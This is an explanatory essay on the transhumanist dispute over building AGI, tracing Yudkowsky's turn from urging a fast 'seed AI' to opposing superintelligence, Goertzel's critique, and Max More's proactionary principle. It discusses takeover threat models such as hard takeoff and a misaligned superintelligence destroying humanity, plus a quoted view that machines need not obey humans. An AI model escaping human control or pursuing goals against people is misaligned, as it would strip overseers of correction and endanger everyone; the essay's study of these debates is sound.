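# Should AGI be built? The dispute between doomers and accelerationists among transhumanists

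## What do transhumanists want, and why does AGI matter to them?

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of the human body and mind. Transhumanists have disagreed for more than twenty years about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Many see AGI as the quickest way to achieve all their other goals, and perhaps the only way quick enough to benefit people now alive. Others expect AGI to kill everyone, though they share those goals and often adopted them on the same mailing lists.

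### The aims

The standard definition, in *Transhumanism* by Humanity+, the movement's main international organisation, has two parts. First, transhumanism is a movement whose members hold that people can and should use "applied reason" to make human life fundamentally better, above all with technologies, available to everyone, that would end ageing and strengthen mind and body. Second, it is the study of what such technologies would bring, including their dangers. By this definition, someone who spends a career studying how these technologies might go wrong is still doing transhumanism.

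*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) combined the same two concerns. The version that Humanity+'s board adopted in 2009 looks forward to a humanity free of ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and "our confinement to planet Earth". It also warns of realistic scenarios in which people lose most or all of what they value, and calls for heavy funding for work to reduce that danger.

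Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* and *What We Do* both put ageing first. In the former, the philosopher Max More describes "posthuman" beings who would no longer suffer disease, ageing and inevitable death, though they would probably face other troubles. Ordinary medicine tries to bring a patient back to normal, but transhumanists want to go further, and *What We Do* sums up the organisation's goal as making people "better than well". Many transhumanists also support cryonics, the preservation of the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

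Enhancement covers memory, concentration and mental energy, and in More's account it also covers feelings, so that each person could have more joy, less anger, or whatever they prefer. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish futurist who helped write the Declaration, says in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *What Happens After Superintelligence?* that people generally like the idea of a better memory. But in one survey he cites, only 9% wanted a hypothetical pill that would make them kinder. He suspects people are afraid of no longer being themselves.

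If people differ that much, there is a case for letting each of them choose. Transhumanists call this freedom over one's own body "morphological freedom". In Humanity+'s *The Transhumanist Manifesto*, the designer Natasha Vita-More says it includes both a right to enhance oneself and a right never to be coerced into it.

### The people

Most of the people in the dispute come from four overlapping groups. The Extropians were a circle around Max More, active from the late 1980s, and the early debates on machine superintelligence took place on their mailing list. Humanity+ was founded in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association, and More's Extropy Institute was one of its predecessors. It campaigns for longer lives and the ethical use of technology, including AI.

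The rationalist community, whose stated subject is how to reason well, grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, and LessWrong, the web forum he founded. Many members share transhumanist hopes, and the community has done much to spread the fear that AI could end humanity.

The longevity movement consists of the scientists, donors and campaigners who think medicine can bring ageing under control. Not all of them would call themselves transhumanists, but David Wood, a British futurist, does. He is also part-time executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which funds experiments on rejuvenating mice. "Longevity escape velocity" is the point at which medicine adds years to people's remaining lives faster than the years go by. Wood (2026) points out in *Removing the pressure to rush* that age-related diseases cause about 70% of all deaths.

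Humanity+ credits both More and Yudkowsky, now opponents on AGI, as contributors to the *Transhumanist FAQ*, an early statement of the movement's ideas. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky were all very active on the Extropians' mailing list in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

### AGI, superintelligence, alignment, existential risk

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. The line between it and AGI is blurry, and people in the dispute often switch between the two. Wood (2025), in *The Oligarch Control Problem*, separates them more sharply than most by defining AGI as AI that matches or outperforms nearly every individual human, and superintelligence as AI that outperforms all of humanity combined. He warns that most people could lose their economic value to AGI, and with it their leverage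 over the machines' owners, and that humans could lose the power to decide anything important under superintelligence.

Alignment means making an AI's goals and behavior fit what people want or what is good for them. What people want is not always good for them, so people who agree that AI should be aligned may still disagree about whether it should obey. The reviewer for Mindplex, who puts himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", takes alignment to mean that humans and machines share core values. He rejects forcing machines to obey and would prefer trade and concessions on both sides.

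An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Sandberg explains in the interview *Neurotech* that a disaster with survivors also counts if it permanently prevents a flourishing future. A lasting worldwide tyranny might therefore count, but a terrible war from which civilisation recovers would not.

### Why AGI has a special place

Transhumanists took an early interest in superintelligent machines. *Transhumanist Values*, by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-founded what is now Humanity+, lists them among the movement's themes, alongside space colonisation. Unlike a gene therapy or a brain implant, AGI could do the unfinished research that the movement's other aims depend on. A machine that could do all intellectual work could study ageing, memory and everything else, in as many copies as there were computers to run them.

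The speed matters most to the old and the sick. Wood often hears people argue that superintelligent AI might cause mass death, but that ageing certainly will without major progress in AI. They may also believe that each day of delay leads to around 100,000 deaths. Wood calls this a "hail Mary" pass, and he doesn't accept that the choice is so stark.

Even a friendly superintelligence would not deliver everything immediately. Sandberg, who shares much of the hope, said in a Future of Life Institute interview that a cargo ship doesn't move faster just because the person who ordered the goods is very smart. New machines would still need to be built and tested.

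AGI's breadth makes it both attractive and dangerous. A bad gene therapy harms the patients who took it, and doctors learn from the failure. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the failure or pursue the other transhumanist aims. Building one also threatens the right to refuse, because people who can decline an implant can't opt out of living in a world that contains a superintelligence, so its builders are choosing for everybody.

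By December 2026, AGI has become a near-term question. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Forecasts still differ widely. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, kept to his forecast of AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in 2026 or 2027. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

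### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

In this dispute, a doomer is someone who thinks AGI is likely to kill everyone and that nobody should build it now. The word comes mostly from opponents. The investor Joe Lonsdale, for example, presents effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement for unrestricted technological progress, as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements". *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* also uses the word critically. Some people who take the danger seriously avoid the label too. According to Digital Watch's summary, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both rejected "doomer" scenarios while granting that the risks are real.

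Mindplex's reviewer treats "doomers" and "transhumanists" as opposing groups with no overlap, but in the same article he counts Yudkowsky, a doomer, among the icons of the Extropians' list.

One complaint about the word "doomer" is that it suggests despair. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, wrote that people worried about AI are "emphatically" not saying that humanity should give up on the benefits, that everyone is doomed unless all development of advanced AI stops, or that nothing can improve the odds. This disclaimer fits Wood well, but it fits Yudkowsky less well because he does say something close to the second claim, at least about superintelligence.

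An accelerationist wants AGI built fast, either for its benefits or because delay does harm too. Some people choose the label. One veteran of the Extropians' lists looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc, found none, and explained in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that the movement was about everything the lists used to discuss. Others who sound like accelerationists refuse the name. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong discussion, believes that AI will probably turn out aligned without special effort but won't identify with e/acc, partly because of doubts about whether a mind could safely leave its biological brain. The same commenter quotes a friend who described the whole quarrel as "transhumanist infighting".

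Wood publicly identified as a transhumanist in *Against Contractionism*, an essay against blunt labels. But in *The vital foundation*, in September 2026, he distanced himself from both "naive accelerationism" and "disturbing doomerism", and wrote that after twenty years of defending transhumanism's reputation he was close to accepting defeat. He prefers "technoprogressive", a name for the socially minded, pro-democracy strand of the movement.

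### A scale of positions

*AI and Human Change*, the invitation to a January 2026 debate between More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky, complains that the argument over AGI has shrunk to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration". Most people in that argument hold a position between the two.

| Position | Example | What he would do about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never with present methods | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Halt work on it worldwide |
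| Slow down | David Wood | Pause it by international agreement, and go on improving more limited AI |
| Build with care | Anders Sandberg | Welcome it, if it is aligned and reliable enough |
| Build, with light restraints | Max More | Rely on liability law and insurance, without a central AI regulator |
| Build as fast as possible | Guillaume Verdon | Speed up progress and let markets adapt to it |

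Yudkowsky states his position in the title of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He once campaigned for superintelligence, and according to Mindplex, he objects specifically to building it out of today's AI models, whose inner workings nobody can properly inspect.

"Slow down" slightly understates Wood's position. In November 2024 he compared four policies on who may work towards superintelligence. He preferred that nobody do so until it is clear how to make it safe, rather than that many organisations do so, each urged to be careful. He kept two stricter or more centralised options in reserve: giving the work to a single body for the whole world, or allowing nobody to do it and also freezing all significant improvements to AI. Like Yudkowsky, he wants superintelligence stopped for now, but he expects "passive" AI below that level to keep delivering benefits in the meantime.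 "Slow down" better describes the position of the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, on the view that people can postpone it but not prevent it.

Sandberg is harder to place because he talks more about conditions than about speed. He told the Future of Life Institute that humanity should ideally become "a kind of cyborg civilization", with superintelligence guiding and coordinating people who can still argue with it. His hopes for safety rest partly on redundancy. If three systems each give a wrong answer one time in ten, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is wrong only about 3% of the time. If each is wrong six times in ten, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. Sandberg thinks AI may cross a similar threshold, after which engineers could make it far more dependable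 by combining systems. But similar models may well make the same mistakes, in which case their errors wouldn't be independent. He also says that even fairly safe AI could severely destabilize the world if it gave people more power to act without making them better at coordinating.

More is the person readers are most likely to put too far along the scale. Under his proactionary principle, what people lose when a technology is restricted must be counted along with the risks of allowing it. According to Mindplex, he stressed in the 2026 debate that everyone is dying and AGI could help. But when Wood portrayed him in a 2023 article as wanting the benefits as quickly as possible, More replied under the article that he was "not advocating" that "without any safety measures", and that several of his proposals would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He would hold the makers and users of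 AI liable for harm, but he opposes a central department of AI. He expects such a department to be captured by the industry it regulates and to block useful work, as he thinks the American nuclear regulator has done.

Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos", is at the far end by his own account. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he wanted to help progress accelerate "rather than attempt to decelerate it", and he thought markets would find the best uses of a new technology better than any planner could. He may not count as a transhumanist, though. The notes contrast transhumanism with e/acc, which has "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and Verdon considers himself a post-humanist.

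## How did a community that wanted AGI come to disagree about it?

The early Extropians saw superintelligence mainly as good news. Max More and Tom Bell launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, the mailing list followed in 1991, and More's statement of Extropian principles included "dynamic optimism". Subscribers wanted longer lives, space travel, nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and uploading (running a detailed copy of a human brain as software). They expected AI smarter than people to bring all of this sooner.

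But the idea had come with a warning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this turning point the singularity and asked whether people could steer events to survive it.

In 1998 Nick Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give transhumanism a form that academics would take seriously. That December, Bostrom argued for precautions in a debate on the Extropians' mailing list with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was nineteen and thought they were a mistake.

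### The case for hurrying

We know Yudkowsky's reasons mostly from essays he wrote in September 2008, about events six to twelve years earlier. In one of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he warned that memory is a reconstruction and said that rereading his old writings would be too painful. But much of his writing from the years up to 2001 survives, and it supports his later account of that period.

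Yudkowsky had grown up on the pro-technology side of an older quarrel. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that at age nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which defended technology against people who expected famine and exhausted resources. By the time he came to AI, he was "allergized" against anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits. In 2008 he still thought this reaction was partly justified. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying drugs that work. More's proactionary principle is based on the same complaint.

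In 1996, Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. He recalled in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008) that he knew at once he would spend his life creating one. That November, he announced a web page to the Extropians (*Sites*, 1996) with an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought they were refusing to admit how much intelligence matters. He reasoned that his own ethics rested on his intelligence, so more intelligence should mean better ethics.

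By 1997 he had an argument meant to settle the question. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same and nothing anyone does is right or wrong, so that possibility has no bearing on what to do. If life does have a meaning, humans have failed for 2,500 years to agree on what it is and need a superintelligence to find out, so building one is right if anything is.

The argument overlooks the possibility that human life matters enormously by every human standard, but no logic would move a machine to care about it. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he had confused an argument that would compel any mind with what people mean when they call something right.

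In September 1998, Yudkowsky already took seriously the outcome that he now warns against, and he still wanted to go as fast as possible. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he told the list that he was still sure superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", he asked, and he added that his commitment would hardly change whether the probabilities in question were 0% or 90%.

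Bostrom then pointed out, in an exchange with Yudkowsky, that some very intelligent people are very wicked. He argued that a superintelligence might recognise what is good and still have no motive to do it, so its builders should give it strong moral drives, preferably ones that set a high value on human survival, and take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He thought an AI should look for correct answers itself, without its builders choosing them for it. If they told it to protect humans and defined "human" too rigidly, people might live for ever in a condition they could neither change nor leave. When Bostrom said that people would want the machines to be kind to them in any case, Yudkowsky replied that making sure of it would be as immoral as torturing children to death.

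In 1998, he opposed constraining a superintelligence because a slightly wrong goal can have monstrous results. He later used much the same observation to argue against building one at all.

### Bill Joy's essay and the replies

In April 2000 *Wired* published a warning from outside the movement, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. A conversation with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, had alarmed Joy. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and the resources of a state, and that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident could do unlimited damage. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous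 lines of research.

Most transhumanists thought this both unworkable and cruel. Max More's essay "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future" argued that a worldwide ban could not hold, and that people would go on dying of conditions the abandoned research might have cured. Kurzweil granted that the dangers were real but would accept only narrow prohibitions, for instance on nanomachines able to copy themselves in the wild. One subscriber to the Extropians' list, more careful than most, noted that Joy seemed to object to some technologies rather than to technology in general.

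Yudkowsky recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008) that he had known the standard arguments against relinquishment and kept using them. In 2008 he still thought technophiles were more or less right about what goes wrong when governments regulate, but he no longer believed that scientists or private companies would do any better.

### An institute to build superintelligence

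Yudkowsky had always agreed with Joy that nanotechnology might kill everyone, but he saw this as a reason to build AI sooner. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. He wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005, before anyone could fight a war with nanoweapons. Programmers around the world would build it as open-source software, and an AI industry would grow up around the code. He argued that supporters should resist any attempt to regulate AI and evade the rules if they lost, and he thought the project might have to move to Australia or even China.

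The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in July 2000 to do this work, with money from the donor Brian Atkins. It soon replaced the open-source plan with a private team. Now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it has become the best-known organisation to hold that nobody should build superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's eventual reversal began with a small doubt. *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates it to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Atkins, who was paying for the project, would probably rather not die, and it seemed wrong to take his money for something he might regret. The plan had been to let superintelligences find their own morality. As a fallback in case they didn't, Yudkowsky started to work out how someone could write a morality into an AI, a subject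 he named "Friendly AI". Having a fallback made it easier for him to question the original plan, and he found more and more problems with it because he now had to think about morality in terms a programmer could use.

That same year, according to *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* by Ben Goertzel, Yudkowsky visited the New York offices of Webmind, a company that was openly trying to build AGI. Goertzel, who ran Webmind's research, remembers that Yudkowsky came to persuade them to stop, or at least to think hard about safety, and that he also showed them Flare, a programming language he was designing for building AGI. Goertzel treats this as the first sign of a lasting contradiction.

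Goertzel's recollection, published 25 years later in a reply to Yudkowsky's book, is the only source for the visit. Part of it fits the documents. In October 2000 Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians' list that he and Goertzel had been trading comments on Friendly AI. Goertzel expected an AI that grew smarter slowly and worked within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that a very rapid rise in intelligence was more likely, or at least that it made sense to design for one. He did not mention asking anyone to stop, and the request would have been odd because his own institute meant to have an AI within the decade. He may have asked, but it seems more likely that Yudkowsky's later beliefs have influenced Goertzel's memory.

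Yudkowsky and Goertzel were on good terms. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out Yudkowsky's designs for a benevolent AI and carried a warm endorsement from Goertzel. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001) described the closure of Webmind on 2 April of that year. Goertzel moved on to a new system called Novamente. In a 2002 essay on the morality of AI, he called his ideas rather different from Yudkowsky's, though the two had much the same aim. He wanted to instil values partly by programming and partly by teaching the machine through experience.

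The institute's work on Friendly AI did not make it more favorable to regulation either. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued for government control of AI. He complained that the institute ignored politics, and quoted its prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

### Bostrom names the danger

The idea that a machine could destroy the world by following instructions was circulating well before Yudkowsky changed his mind. In autumn 2000, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that an AI asked to settle a famous mathematical conjecture might turn the Solar System into computing hardware. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, gave his side of the public disagreement that followed. He had spoken just before Minsky and tried to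 answer him from the floor. In a ruder message to the Extropians in October, he said that Minsky had not got very far with the problem.

Bostrom used the same example in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which gave the subject its vocabulary. A badly programmed superintelligence was high on his list, and he thought it would be a mistake to put the chance of an existential disaster of any kind below 25%. Because he counted lost potential as well as extinction, the list also included a permanent halt to technological progress. People who fear AGI and people who fear a lasting ban on it can therefore both cite the paper.

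In 2003, Bostrom combined the doomers' main argument with something close to the accelerationists' timetable. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003), he held that superintelligence would not be just one more technological development, and he described a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because someone gave it the wrong goal. He also reasoned that if superintelligence was coming anyway, it should come before advanced nanotechnology, since it could then help people through the other dangers. He favoured developing it as soon as possible, with great care.

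### Yudkowsky changes his mind

By his own account, Yudkowsky spent 2001 repairing his plan. He admitted a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and each small concession let him keep the strategy while adjusting his reasons for it. He still intended to start coding as soon as the institute had the money.

The break came in late 2002, when, as Yudkowsky (2008) recounts in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he looked back at his 1997 proposals, saw what they would really have done, and knew he had to stop. He had changed his understanding of optimisation, the process by which a mind steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. The outcomes that humans would call good are a tiny fraction of those a powerful mind might pursue, and intelligence itself does not lead a machine to pursue them. He thought researchers who replied "How can you be so sure I won't win the lottery?"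 were treating their own ignorance as a reason to go on.

He put as much weight on a change of attitude. He had always worn a seat belt because he knew he could die, but he had never felt that the future could be lost too. He had reasoned that if he delayed, a less careful project would get there first. That was true, but even the best project available would save nobody if it was not good enough. From then on, his rule was to wait until he positively knew it was safe to proceed.

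No known document from 2002 records the decision as he made it, so the date and his reasons rest on his own account. The change itself is beyond dispute, because his 2008 essays contradict his 1999 plan.

In the comments on the last of those essays, Yudkowsky argued with Shane Legg, a former Webmind employee who co-founded DeepMind two years later. Legg thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. He also thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on doing the safety work first would lose the race and have no influence on the outcome. Yudkowsky answered that the two problems were the same, because a Friendly AI was an AGI with most of the possible designs ruled out as unstable. He said other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic difficulties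 he had already found. Another commenter put it more simply, saying that getting there faster was pointless unless you knew that your plan led somewhere good.

Legg's objection proved accurate as a forecast, since DeepMind and its rivals did move faster than the theorists. But their speed does not show that what they build is safe, and Legg had not answered him on that point.

### The "Scary Idea"

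Even so, the two sides shared institutions for years. Reason (2007) reported that the institute's 2007 Singularity Summit drew about 600 people to San Francisco. People of all persuasions spoke at these summits. In 2008, the institute and Goertzel's company provided the first money for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, even though the institute's most famous researcher was telling people not to start that kind of work.

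Goertzel held the title of Director of Research during this period. In his reply to Yudkowsky's book, he dates the job to the "early aughts", but his 2010 account, written much nearer the time, ties it to the OpenCog funding and is probably more reliable. In that account, OpenCog was the only research he directed there, and he gave up the title after the institute decided that the project was outside its focus. They parted without hostility. In 2010 he was still an adviser to the institute and chaired Humanity+, whose board included the institute's head, Michael Vassar.

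That October Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, made the disagreement public. Readers sympathetic to the institute had been telling him that his work would kill everyone, and one had compared it to committing the Holocaust. The "Scary Idea" was his name for the claim that advanced AGI, built without a design that is provably safe, will very probably end the human race. He said that he could find no careful argument for it anywhere, so he put one together himself from four premises:

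1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift away from them.
3. A "hard takeoff", in which an AGI improves itself so fast that nobody can intervene, is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably friendly design will probably produce a machine with no respect for humans' right to exist.

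He agreed that the conclusion follows if you accept the premises. He found the first plausible, though he wondered whether broad intelligence might bring empathy with it. He rejected the second because human values have changed throughout history and survived. He thought the third, a hard takeoff, was possible, but only after machines had plainly reached the level of a very intelligent human, and he expected them to approach that level gradually. He said he had no strong sense of the odds of the fourth.

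Goertzel also doubted that anyone could meet the institute's standard. A proof that an AGI was friendly would rest on assumptions about physics, which scientists may revise, and would need a mathematical definition of "friendly", which nobody has. He expected any AGI efficient enough to run on real computers to be somewhat unpredictable. So he proposed to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics by experiment, and then let humanity decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He added that if his critics could call him a mass murderer, he could say they were killing his grandmother, since people were dying whom AGI might save.

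Yudkowsky's readers discussed Goertzel's argument on LessWrong. One objected that he had the second premise wrong. The main worry was that programmers would fail to give an AGI roughly human values, having badly underestimated how complicated those values are, rather than that an AGI with such values would drift. This correction is good and weakens Goertzel's reply, because the fact that humans have kept their values through many changes is little evidence that engineers can write them down. Others questioned his claim that Bostrom rejected the Scary Idea. Goertzel himself later called Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* an "anti-AGI work".

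Goertzel's complaint that the institute had never properly published its case was better founded, and some of its sympathisers agreed. A LessWrong thread about his post, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), led within three days to another, "What I would like the SIAI to publish". The institute did produce formal statements. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, which it had existed to bring about ten years earlier.

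### From Friendly AI to giving up on it

For some years after this, Yudkowsky still meant to solve the problem himself. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own, and described his institute's mission as "just go do it".

Friendly AI depended on someone designing a mind and choosing its goals. But from about 2012 the successful systems were neural networks, which engineers train on huge amounts of data and cannot simply inspect to see how they work. Mindplex reports that Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project for this reason. In April 2022 he announced, half-jokingly, that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity", and in June he published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. By then he was the movement's most vocal advocate of stopping, though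 he had earlier been the most vocal in urging speed.

### Different values or different predictions?

Goertzel and the institute wanted nearly the same things. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with a list of what the two men agreed on. Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, listed first that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology can prevent it, and second that humans can enhance themselves by merging with technology. In 2010 Goertzel had written that he hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" and that anyone who preferred to stay an ordinary human should be able to. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that when he thought of the bad hands people are dealt, he thought first of death and old age.

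They disagreed mostly about what would happen. Goertzel's programme of studying artificial toddlers makes sense only if they stay toddlers long enough for people to learn from them, and not if one might become a superintelligence over a weekend. The economist Robin Hanson, another veteran of the Extropians' circle, argued with Yudkowsky about this in 2008, in the exchange collected by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. Hanson expected progress to spread across many firms and machines, while Yudkowsky thought that one self-improving system could leave everyone else behind.

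Different predictions don't fully explain the disagreement. Goertzel admitted that he could not estimate the odds of a takeoff going well, but he wanted to proceed. Yudkowsky thought that not knowing the odds was itself the reason to stop. People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about which side has to prove its case, and their answer depends partly on how much weight they give to the people who will die during a delay. One reader of the 2012 dialogue didn't understand how Goertzel could call it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people value, yet be puzzled by other people's alarm. Goertzel replied, in effect, that showing a disaster is possible is much less than showing it is likely.

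It is harder to say whether Yudkowsky's own conversion was a change of belief or of values. In his 1999 plan, he defined failure as the end of all intelligent life in the Solar System, and wrote that billions of human deaths would "probably" count as a partial failure as well. By 2008 his writing clearly expressed a different view. He would say that he had always wanted whatever was right and had been mistaken about what that was, which would make the change a correction of belief. But in practice he went from being willing to give up human survival for the singularity to wanting to protect it above all else. Some people who shared his early view never gave it up. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis, for example, went on arguing that godlike machines might be worth the risk of human extinction, and his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about values.

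## Why do some transhumanists think not building AGI is the greater danger?

Max More's reason for wanting AGI is nearly the opposite of Hugo de Garis's, because More hopes that machines will keep people from dying. He has built up his case over twenty years, in a rule for judging new technologies (2004), in essays against the calls to pause AI (2023), and in a series on the singularity in his Substack newsletter (2025). Put together, it has four steps:

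1. Everyone now alive is dying of ageing.
2. AGI may be the best chance of stopping that.
3. Delay therefore costs lives that AGI might have saved.
4. A ban that really prevented AGI would need worldwide control so severe that it would itself threaten human freedom.

Max More concludes that refusing to build AGI is the greater danger. Mindplex reports that in the January 2026 debate, he described ageing as the extinction of everyone now alive.

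Ageing will kill most people now alive if nobody stops it. Calling these deaths "extinction" adds a value judgement. Ageing is not an existential risk by Bostrom's definition, because children replace their parents and humanity goes on. Only someone who cares mainly about people who already exist would consider everyone now alive dying of old age as bad as everyone dying at once and leaving no descendants.

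The second step is a forecast, and More is less confident of it than his argument requires. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco reports that More doubts whether today's AI designs will lead to superintelligence, or solve a problem as complicated as ageing, in the immediate future. More recommends cryonics to anyone interested in the future, because medical breakthroughs may come too late for his generation. In 2023 he also favoured special-purpose AI over general AI, according to Cannon's *AI Apocalypse* (2023), which summarises More's essay "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". If AI built only for biology could defeat ageing, as Wood hopes, far fewer people would die because of a delay to AGI.

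The third step also depends on a premise that the list leaves out, that AGI probably won't kill the patients. In Cannon's summary, More gives several reasons to think it won't. People have wrongly predicted global disasters for centuries, and tales of apocalypse sell books and films, so he wants strong evidence before he believes another such prediction. He appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. He also expects there to be many competing AIs with conflicting goals, so that no single one could take over.

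The record of failed predictions of human extinction is weak evidence, because people could be here to examine it only if those predictions had failed. Comparative advantage shows that a superintelligence could gain by trading with humans, but not that it would trade if it could take what it wanted. More's point about competition is better, but competition helps people only if the competing machines have some reason to protect them.

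### The proactionary principle

When nobody can agree on the odds, a lot depends on who has to prove their case. More's answer came out of an Extropy Institute conference in 2004, where Kurzweil and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey were among the keynote participants. More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, begins from the claim that people's freedom to innovate technologically is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". He draws from it four rules for judging any proposed restriction:

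- Judge dangers and benefits by the scientific evidence, whatever the public happens to fear.
- Count what the restrictions themselves would cost, and also the value of whatever people would miss because of them.
- Favour measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts" and with a high expectation value, meaning a good result on average once each possible outcome is weighted by its probability.
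- "Protect people's freedom to experiment, innovate, and progress."

*The Proactionary Principle* makes seven detailed points, the first of which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. More (2005) sent a revised wording of the principle to the Extropians' list for comment, and a later version includes a trigger for decision makers to revisit a decision once conditions may have changed.

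More meant all this as a replacement for the precautionary principle, which has no single wording. The strong version, which he quotes from the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not established scientifically", and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. The milder Rio Declaration of 1992 covers only threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and allows only cost-effective measures to go ahead without full scientific certainty.

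Max More rejects every version of the precautionary principle. He thinks its supporters imagine the worst case for a new technology but no harm from doing without it, even though infection and hunger keep killing people in the meantime. He argues that applying the principle in the past would have left people without chlorinated water or X-rays. He prefers the common law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. This works for most technologies, but lawsuits would be impossible after human extinction. Fear of liability might still make a company careful beforehand if its managers believed in the danger.

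The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing in 2015 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist-leaning think tank, complained that Nick Bostrom's idea of existential risk was precautionary and rather un-transhumanist. He thought a disaster that killed a large part of humanity was much more likely than one that killed everyone.

The two principles may be closer than More allows. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares the precautionary principle with a pro-innovation rival much like More's and finds that the weak forms of the two do not contradict each other on AI. Both require regulators to count in full what society loses when they wrongly block an innovation.

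### A ten-year ban under each principle

Suppose that governments propose to forbid anyone to build AGI for ten years.

The ban is easy to justify under the Wingspread wording. Serious researchers say AGI could kill people, and although nobody has established exactly how, the wording doesn't require proof. AI companies would instead have to show that AGI is safe, and the ban would have to continue past ten years if they still couldn't do so. The Rio wording is harder to satisfy. Extinction is irreversible, but supporters would also have to show that the ban was cost-effective, which means estimating what people would lose by going ten years without AGI.

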